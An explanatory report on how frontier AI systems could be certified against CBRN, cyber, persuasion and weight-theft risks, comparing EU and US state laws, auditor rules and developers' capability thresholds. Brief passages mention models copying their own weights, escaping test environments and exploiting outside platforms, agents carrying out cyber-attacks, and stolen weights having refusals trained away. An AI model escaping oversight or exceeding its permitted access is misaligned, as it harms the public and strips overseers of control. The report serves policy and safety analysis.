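# Certifying AI systems against catastrophic misuse: how auditors would test for CBRN assistance, cyber offence, persuasion and theft of model weights

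## What certification means and what it would cover

Certification of an AI system against catastrophic misuse is a formal statement by an outside party that the system, and the company that builds it, meet stated requirements for preventing very large deliberate harm. It would cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber-attacks, large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, and theft of the model, which gives the thief all its abilities. It would apply to the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a system as frontier if it trails the best by no more than a year on a broad set of standard tests. They find that even the best outside assessments of such systems lack features that are routine in older industries, such as independent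 auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

### From a test to a certificate

The terms for this kind of checking come from those older industries. *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines most of them. Both organizations write voluntary technical standards for use worldwide. To see how the terms differ, suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon.

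An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. To test for help with biological weapons, biologists might ask the model for the kind of advice that a would-be weapon-maker lacks, and grade its answers. This yields a measurement, such as the share of answers that were useful, but deciding whether 30% is alarming or reassuring requires a separate standard.

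Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a claim is true. Suppose the developer has published a low score on such a test. A verifier would ask for the raw transcripts, check that the score belongs to the version going on sale, and perhaps rerun part of the test. If everything matches, the company has reported honestly, though the test may still have been a poor one. ISO/IEC use "verification" for claims about past events and results, and "validation" for claims about future use, which evidence can only show to be plausible. The developer's announcement is largely a prediction about what strangers will manage to do with the model after release. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more loosely, for checking any specific claim, commitment or property.

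An audit is an independent check of an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that outsiders cannot see. The auditor of the biology claim would examine how the company produced its score, including who designed the test, how long they had, whether staff tried several versions and published the mildest result, and who decided that the model was fit for release. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings.

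ISO/IEC define certification as third-party attestation, meaning a statement, based on a decision, that an object has been shown to meet the requirements. A company's statement about its own product is a declaration, and checks by a hired consultant under the company's control still count as the company's own. A customer who tests the model before buying it is a second party, because it has an interest as a user. Only a body that is independent of the developer and has no user interest in the model can certify it.

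The announcement could not go on a certificate as it stands, because a certifier needs a stated requirement and "cannot help anyone" does not specify who the person is, how much help counts or what the comparison is. Researchers measure uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with the model than without it. A certificate might then state that, in tests finished by a given date, a named version raised the success rate of people without biological training by less than a set margin. This claim is much narrower than the announcement, which readers can easily forget when they see only a certification logo on a website. According to ISO/IEC, even the narrower claim offers assurance and is not in itself a legal guarantee.

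Policymakers have not settled on certification as the goal. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, describes proposals for outside bodies that would certify models against specific claims. It also describes proposals for audits of particular uses, a government body that would approve systems before release, and assessors who would work inside the companies.

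### Accreditation

A certificate is only as reliable as the body that issued it, so older industries check the certifiers too. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a certifier, laboratory or inspection body is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific activity. ISO's *Competency or management system based standards?* (2021) explains that accreditation bodies, which national governments usually appoint or recognise, visit the certifier, examine its staff and methods, and judge whether it can do the work. Their peers in other countries evaluate them in turn. ISO itself writes standards but does not certify anyone. This system already operates in AI for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page describes the British standards body as the first certifier that UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, accredited for the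 standard.

Accreditation covers only a published scope. In the biology example, a firm accredited to audit management procedures has not thereby shown that it can judge a test of biological knowledge, and there is no common standard for that second skill. In the accord signed at the White House in September 2026, leading AI companies promised outside assessors but did not define who qualifies, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise through checks of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain from the remedy she recommends, but the evaluators who spoke to NPR also described a field with no standards for how they work with the companies or what goes into their reports. Shortly before the accord, on 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that will require AI auditors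 to register and let some of them earn a state credential, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Private schemes are filling part of the gap. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced its accreditation for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025. The underwriting company watched Sensiba carry out an audit before granting it full accreditation, and also runs the technical tests that go into each certificate. ISO/IEC allow an accreditation body to draw its authority from the owner of a scheme, but fewer separate organisations do the checking here than when UKAS accredits BSI and BSI certifies the client.

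### What a management-system certificate covers

A frontier developer could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate today. The certificate would cover how the developer manages AI, though a buyer might well take it as evidence that the developer's models are safe. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assess risks and impacts, audit itself, review the results and correct what went wrong. The organisation sets its own objectives and the boundaries of the system that the auditor will examine. It may also leave out controls from the standard's reference list if it justifies the omission in writing.

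The auditor certifies the management system and, in ISO's words, "not the organization or its products and services themselves". Two developers that fully follow the same procedures can both hold the certificate, even if one's model has little knowledge of biology and the other's could guide a novice through the hardest parts of making a weapon. The certificate shows that each company has a process for assessing such a risk, but not what the assessment found.

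The European Commission's Joint Research Centre observed that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, whereas the EU's AI Act addresses harm to individuals. It asked for standards that also cover systems and products. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires.

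Good management still matters. Even ISO's standards for testing laboratories include management requirements, because a laboratory without them cannot produce reliable results consistently. The same is true of a developer whose test records an auditor has to trust. But the certificate is evidence about the company, and only weak evidence about any one model.

Certificates and assessments exist for individual AI products. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports on an assessment from October 2026 that tests finished language-model applications for correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and summary quality. Sensiba describes AIUC-1 as also assessing individual agents, through a review of code and logs and thousands of hostile prompts. These schemes are right to examine individual products, but they mostly measure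 properties that matter to business customers. A chatbot could summarise accurately and stay polite while still having dangerous knowledge of virology.

### Weights, interfaces, agents and safeguards

A model consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers learned in training. Like other data, they fit on storage devices and can be copied perfectly. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

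Most users never handle a model's weights. They type into a website or connect their own software to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and receive only its answer. This is access through an interface, and it lets the developer control every exchange. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download, and auditing those models for protection against theft makes no sense. Brundage and colleagues restrict their auditing scheme largely to closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights, because auditor access and the available protections are so different for open-weight models.

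Many safeguards, the measures that stop or detect misuse, depend on control of the interface. Training can teach a model to refuse certain requests, and this behaviour is stored in the weights. The other safeguards operate outside the model: classifiers (smaller programs that scan questions and answers for dangerous content), checks on who holds an account, and monitoring of use over time. Safeguards can differ between users. NPR describes refusals aimed at the general public, and Brundage and colleagues note that some customers receive versions with fewer restrictions. A certificate therefore has to name the version and the group of users it covers.

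The developer's claim about biological weapons could mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but its safeguards keep it out of the answers. In either case, the model could give the same reassuring answers when tested through the public interface. Auditors could tell the two cases apart only by testing the model with the safeguards removed.

An agent is a model with software around it that lets it run programs, search the web or operate other systems. It looks at the result of each action and decides on the next step, often for hours. The same weights can do far more with tools than in a conversation. Brundage and colleagues therefore count a company as a developer if it adds significant features, such as tool use, to someone else's model. Agents are also harder to test. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model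 to a full system to several agents working together adds more sources of variation in the result.

### Four risk areas, two kinds of object

ISO/IEC uses the term "object" for whatever the requirements apply to, which can be a product, a claim, an organisation or a combination of these. Certification against catastrophic misuse needs to cover both the model and the company that holds it. For CBRN weapons, cyber-attack and persuasion, testers examine what the model can do and then what its safeguards let through. For theft, auditors examine the company's networks and premises, the staff who can reach the weights and the records of who did, because testing the model can't show whether an engineer could take a copy.

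A certificate limited to these four areas would not cover all the dangers of AI. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors assess harm that systems cause unintentionally, for instance by pursuing the wrong goal, and social effects such as addiction.

The two objects depend on each other, most plainly because the safeguards can be relied on only while the weights are secure. Suppose a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, but the product's safeguards block every such request that the testers try. A certifier might reasonably pass it. If a thief then copies the weights, the classifiers, account checks and monitoring stay on the developer's servers. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but the thief can remove them with further training. After that, only the model's raw ability matters. Even careful tests of the safeguards no longer apply to the stolen copy, and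 withdrawing the certificate would not recover it.

How much security a company needs depends on what its model can do. If the model has dangerous skills, its theft is a public danger rather than mainly a commercial loss, and the company has to withstand stronger attackers. The cyber tests are also relevant to security, because a model that can break into well-defended networks could be used to attack its own developer's network. Concern about weight exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights, includes copying by the model itself. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one of these parts an "abstraction error". They add that a model can cause harm even if it never goes on sale, which is a reason to examine how the company uses it internally.

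### The order of work

These dependencies largely determine the order of steps in a certification. First, a regulator, a standards body or the parties themselves have to set the requirements. The second step is to set the thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which stronger protection becomes mandatory. This has to happen before testing, because a developer who already knows the scores could set the thresholds just above them. ISO/IEC require the same order for any audit. The third step is to appoint an auditor and agree what it may see, which determines how far anyone can rely on its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels to express that degree of reliance.

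The auditor tests ability before safeguards, because safeguards matter little if the model cannot do the dangerous task even with its refusals removed. If it can, the auditor then tests whether the safeguards work. The security audit follows. Auditors use the ability results to decide how strong an attacker to assume, and the research organisation RAND has drawn up a scale of security levels for this. In practice, these middle steps repeat. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before a release.

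The certification decision is a separate step, and ISO/IEC place a review before it. The certifier checks whether the tests were suitable and sufficient as well as what they found, and may conclude that the developer has not demonstrated what it needed to. If the certifier issues a certificate, it then begins monitoring and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, to treat the finding as lapsed when those conditions fail, and to reassess after a new release or a serious incident.

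## What laws, codes and voluntary agreements require

None of the main regimes in Europe or the United States yet certifies models as safe against catastrophic misuse. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois mostly require frontier developers to assess the dangers, document how they manage them and report serious incidents. Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, which starts in 2028 and checks whether the company complies with the law. The US federal government has relied largely on voluntary promises. An auditor could take a list of risks from these texts, but they don't set the standard a model would have to meet to be certified.

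### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

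The Act sets out these duties in a few lines, and a voluntary code supplies the detail. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask the companies that sign it to assess at least four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation (the Code's name for the persuasion risk) and loss of control (people no longer being able to direct or stop the model).

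Each signatory writes a framework that divides every risk into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The signatory also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have already reached. Before a model goes on sale, the signatory carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable by criteria it has chosen and justified itself. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It runs lighter tests throughout the model's life and reviews the framework at least once a year.

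The company's own staff run most of the tests, but the Code also calls for independent external evaluators. A company can forgo external evaluation if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, or if its model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The company must also state which attackers it intends to withstand, including outside criminals and its own insiders, and protect the model weights against them.

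Most of the resulting paperwork goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company sends the office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The company publishes only summaries, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks. The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

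Samwald and colleagues state at the outset that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office could find that a company had broken the law even if it followed every measure in the Code. Signing the Code is some evidence that a company is meeting its legal duties, but weaker evidence that any particular model is safe.

### Three American states with one template

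California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains the full wording of the template. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but does not need a safety framework.

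The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The harm must result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyber-attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

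A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. When it releases a model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer does the testing, and the wording seems to let it report that no outsider took part. It also sends the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally. In Illinois, it does this every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. The California Legislature exempted such reports from the state's public-records law.

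According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California allows developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, an Illinois developer must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours.

California's Attorney General enforces a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation (Governor of California, 2025). Illinois and New York allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million.

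Law firms' notes differ on when the Illinois governor signed SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July 2026, while Levi and colleagues give 6 July. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that he signed it on a Monday, which fits 6 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin on 1 January 2028. New York's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

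The sources disagree more about New York's definition. Levi and colleagues say it has a casualty threshold of 100 people and covers only models whose computing cost more than $100 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amended law should be close to California's, which has a 50-person threshold and no cost test. The 100-person and $100 million figures both appear in the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the amendment, so Levi and colleagues may have combined two versions.

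### How well the texts cover the four areas

| Regime | CBRN weapons | Cyber-attack | Persuasion | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Security measures and a five-day report |
| California SB 53 | Expert-level help | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight | No | Framework must describe protection of unreleased weights |
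| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | No | Similar to California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | No | As in California, with a yearly audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No area specified | No area specified | No area specified | No area specified |

Each American entry is narrower than it looks. For CBRN weapons, the Illinois definition excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This sensibly keeps a developer from being blamed when its model repeats a textbook. But if a model gathered scattered public facts into a plan that a novice could follow, a court would have to decide whether the plan was already public in a similar form.

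The cyber part of the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk depends on whether a human directs the attack. An attack on a power company falls within the definition if a criminal sets an agent running and leaves it alone, but seems to fall outside it, whatever the damage, if the criminal directs every step and uses the model only as an adviser. This boundary is odd for a law about misuse, because misuse usually has a person behind it. An auditor who tested only for what the definition covers would measure autonomous attacks and could ignore help to human hackers.

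None of the three state laws covers persuasion as a danger in its own right. The list of crimes includes extortion and theft by false pretence, which a model could commit through persuasive messages, but they count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the harm reaches the thresholds for casualties or property. A campaign that misled millions of voters might meet neither threshold. Other American laws deal with narrower kinds of influence. California's SB 1119, which the governor signed in September 2026, protects minors who talk to companion chatbots and requires independent child-safety audits of the operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). So far, California has not required audits for catastrophic risk.

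Illinois requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but they must report a theft as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". They would not have to report it under that rule if the thief copied the weights but had not used them. The European Code would give them five days to report the same breach. A stolen copy can do harm long after the theft, and if the authorities learn of it only once someone is hurt, they have lost the chance to prepare.

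### What an Illinois auditor certifies

Among the state laws, the Illinois audit requirement comes closest to certification. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

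The Act requires an audit of the developer's compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10, which covers frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering "the Act's obligations", but the state's incident-reporting deadlines, whistleblower protections and yearly disclosure statement are in other sections. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules. The lead auditor then signs to certify the results.

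Suppose a developer's framework promises a test of biological knowledge before each release, and extra safeguards if the score exceeds a set level. The auditor would check that the developer ran the test on the version it released and added the safeguards if the score required them. This would catch a company that breaks its own promises. But the developer chose the test and the level. If it chose a weak test or a very high level and kept to its framework, the auditor could truthfully report substantial compliance for a model that gives a novice real help with a weapon.

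The audit comes closest to examining the model itself when it checks the rule on truthful statements. Section 10 forbids a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. If a developer announced that its new model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, an auditor would have reason to ask what evidence it had, though a careful company could avoid the question by claiming less.

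The auditor has access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives a redacted copy. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces the civil penalties, but the Act does not require a favourable audit result for a company to sell a model or keep it on the market.

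### California's rules for auditors

California has taken the opposite approach to Illinois and regulated auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates a voluntary state credential, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a register that everyone who sells "covered AI audits" must join. Both laws define a covered AI audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. As in Illinois, these audits mainly examine the company's conduct.

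SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. It is also not a state endorsement of any AI system or model, and the responsible agency must say so prominently on its website. Each IVO reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding. These reports need not include findings about particular models.

Under California's SB 813, the incentive to hire an auditor is that the audit may help the developer in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That could become valuable. In the week of 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyber-attacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. But SB 813's standards do not exist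 yet, so no developer can cite such an audit.

According to Mondaq, AB 1405 requires an audit report to state, among other things, the audit's scope, results and limitations, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years. The public will be able to report registered auditors for misconduct, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill.

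As passed, SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to produce criteria for IVOs, and AB 1405 set a deadline of 1 January 2029 for the register. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to move faster. Mondaq reports a new deadline of 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria, but gives two different dates for the register, 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins on 1 January 2029.

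### The federal position

Federal policy consists of executive actions and voluntary promises. The executive actions include Executive Order 14409 and a classified cyber review, announced in August 2026, that excludes open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act is only a draft federal law. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

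The main voluntary agreement is the White House Accord, which President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord has no legal force, so a company would not be fined for dropping its auditor, though doing so would be embarrassing.

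A federal standard could eventually replace parts of the state laws. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules, but only if the federal version is at least substantially equivalent and includes independent audits. The Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor and would have to become much more specific to meet that condition.

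### California's proposals of November 2026

On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations that would make California's voluntary system compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Californian auditors would test models against the state's standards, whereas Illinois auditors check whether a company followed its own framework.

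UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by Anadolu Agency, says that licensed auditors (IVOs) would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters adds that the state could revoke an IVO's licence and might assign auditors to companies, which would otherwise choose their own. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

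State officials could also order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it in court. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of this is law. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In his statement to CalMatters, Becerra mentioned incident reporting and shutdown powers but not the licensing of auditors, so the licensing proposal's future may be less certain.

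### The dispute over mandatory vetting

Supporters argue mainly that companies should not judge their own products. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state cannot expect industry to "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Illinois governor JB Pritzker said when he signed SB 315 that, without rules, a few companies can escape accountability while ordinary people bear the consequences (Daily Herald). Newsom's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Those incidents are good evidence that the companies' own precautions have failed, but they don't show that an auditor would have found the weaknesses in time.

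Some developers also want binding rules. OpenAI supported both of California's auditing laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Capability-based rules depend on what a model can do, whereas the state laws cover models based on how much computing was used to train them, which is easier to measure but only a rough guide to danger. Newsom objected to a similar feature when he vetoed a broader bill in 2024, saying it applied strict standards based on size without adequately considering whether systems operated in high-risk settings.

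The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. A developer might then have to pass slightly different audits in each state. SB 813 partly addresses this complaint by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to accept audits done for similar rules elsewhere. But the complaint would be stronger if California wrote its own compulsory safety standards, as the November recommendations propose. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration opposes all state regulation of AI developers.

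The California Chamber of Commerce raised a harder objection, that AI auditors have no objective standards to apply. Its representative called AB 1405 "premature" and argued that a register without such standards would encourage audits of inconsistent or doubtful quality and so breed distrust, according to a summary of her testimony by Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings. At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits with the audited financial statements that businesses depend on. The comparison supports both sides, because financial audits do strengthen public confidence, but their auditors work to detailed accounting rules that everyone shares.

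The Chamber's objection has some merit in Illinois, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards cover how to gather evidence and stay independent, but not how much help with a biological weapon is too much. The objection is a better argument for writing standards than against auditing, since a state could wait a long time for the industry to agree on them. Others have proposed a federal or industry-funded body to write them, including Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, in July 2026.

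California may set criteria first. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to consider how each prospective IVO measures risk. If the agency meets its deadline of 1 May 2027, its criteria will be public eight months before audits begin in Illinois, and auditors there could adopt them.

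## Setting the danger thresholds a model is tested against

Before testing a model for help with biological weapons, someone has to decide how much help would be dangerous, and in whose hands. Capability thresholds record that decision, and so far developers have mostly written their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025.

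### Threat models

Setting a threshold starts with a threat model, a plausible path from the AI model to a catastrophe. To be testable, the threat model has to specify who the attacker is, their skill and resources, the steps to the harm, which step the AI might make easier, and what the attacker could do without the AI.

To test the fear that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons, a tester could narrow it to a group of three people with undergraduate science degrees, a modest budget and no help from a state. The group would have to choose a pathogen, obtain it, produce it in quantity and release it. A chatbot cannot supply materials, but it might help when laboratory work goes wrong, so production is a sensible step to test. An experiment could then measure whether people with this training complete harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty more often with the model than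 with only textbooks and a search engine.

The test would depend on the attacker. Experienced scientists in a state weapons programme can already do routine laboratory work, so the tester would need to check whether the model speeds up their research or improves its results. Meta's 2025 framework, which METR quotes, therefore separates small cells of people with low or moderate skill from well-resourced groups of experts. A test for cyber-attacks might compare how well a criminal gang could find a weakness in a hospital's network with the model's help and with only the hacking tools it already has.

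### The expected-harm formula

A threat model describes how harm could happen. To estimate how much harm the AI would add, analysts can multiply three quantities:

*added expected harm per year = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × harm per success*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups a year attempt an attack, that the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and that each successful attack kills 1,000 people. Across 100 groups, that increase of 0.1 percentage points gives 0.1 extra successful attacks a year, or 100 extra expected deaths a year. This is a long-run average. There would be about one extra attack every ten years, and most years would have none.

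The chance of success is probably the least certain input, because serious attempts are rare and experiments can cover only parts of an attempt. If the model raised the chance from 0.01% to 0.02%, it would add 10 expected deaths a year, compared with 1,000 if it raised the chance from 1% to 2%. The chance doubles in both cases, so a study that reports only a doubling leaves the expected harm uncertain by a factor of 100.

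The effect also depends on which step the model eases. If an attacker must complete four steps in order, with chances of 50%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the overall chance of success is the 0.1% in the example. Even perfect help with the first step could only double that chance, because half of the attackers already complete it. Perfect help with either of the 10% steps would raise it tenfold. A high score on a test of the first step would therefore be much less alarming than the same score on a test of a harder step.

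The formula treats the number of attempts and the harm per success as fixed, but a model could change both. If easy access to expert advice encouraged 150 groups to try instead of 100, each with a 0.2% chance of success, the expected deaths would rise from 100 a year without the model to 300 with it. A model that helped experts design a worse weapon would mainly increase the harm per success. Many developers set a lower threshold for giving more people the ability to make known weapons and a higher one for helping experts make new ones.

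### How the developers' definitions compare

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that threat models and thresholds vary between companies. The table shows how much they vary for chemical and biological weapons. METR collected the definitions in December 2025, except for those in the last row, which come from a template policy it wrote for companies following the EU Code of Practice.

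| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production of a regulated or new biological one |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain CBRN weapons, and deploy them |
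| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | A moderately resourced state programme | Develop CBRN weapons much more effectively |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft, High | An expert, or someone with medium skill | Develop and deliver a new CBRN threat (expert) or a known one (medium skill) |
| METR's example | A non-expert | Develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people |

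Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since adopted two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It sets them by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one.

These differences mean the same model could pass one scheme and fail another. Suppose a model gives a science graduate real help in making a known chemical weapon that would probably kill about twenty people. The model would reach OpenAI's High threshold, which has no minimum number of deaths, but not METR's example threshold. It might not reach Google DeepMind's either, depending on what "severe" means. If it gave no useful advice on deploying the weapon, it might also stay below Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold.

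At the expert end, suppose another model greatly speeds up a state programme's work on a known biological agent. This would meet the wording of CBRN-4 ("substantially accelerating existing processes"). It would meet OpenAI's Critical definition only if the threat was new or the model could complete the production cycle without people.

A danger threshold also depends on what the model's help is measured against. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A company that compared each model with whatever was already on the market could miss a gradual increase. If four successive models each raised a novice's chance of success by a fifth, no single increase would look large, but together they would more than double it. Meta's 2025 framework had a similar weakness because it asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat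 scenario. A model that matched a competitor's dangerous abilities might not meet that test.

The thresholds also have gaps in coverage. OpenAI's cover biological and chemical weapons but leave out nuclear and radiological ones. METR leaves the same two out of its example because it expects radiological weapons to kill relatively few people and thinks AI can't overcome the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material. Of the twelve policies, METR lists only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's as covering manipulation or persuasion. An auditor who relied on the other companies' definitions would have nothing to test in that area, although the EU Code requires its signatories to assess it.

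### Turning a definition into a score

Phrases such as "meaningful assistance" still leave testers to decide which result counts. The EU Code requires companies to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the company's model has not reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates this with a cyber tier that a model reaches if it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

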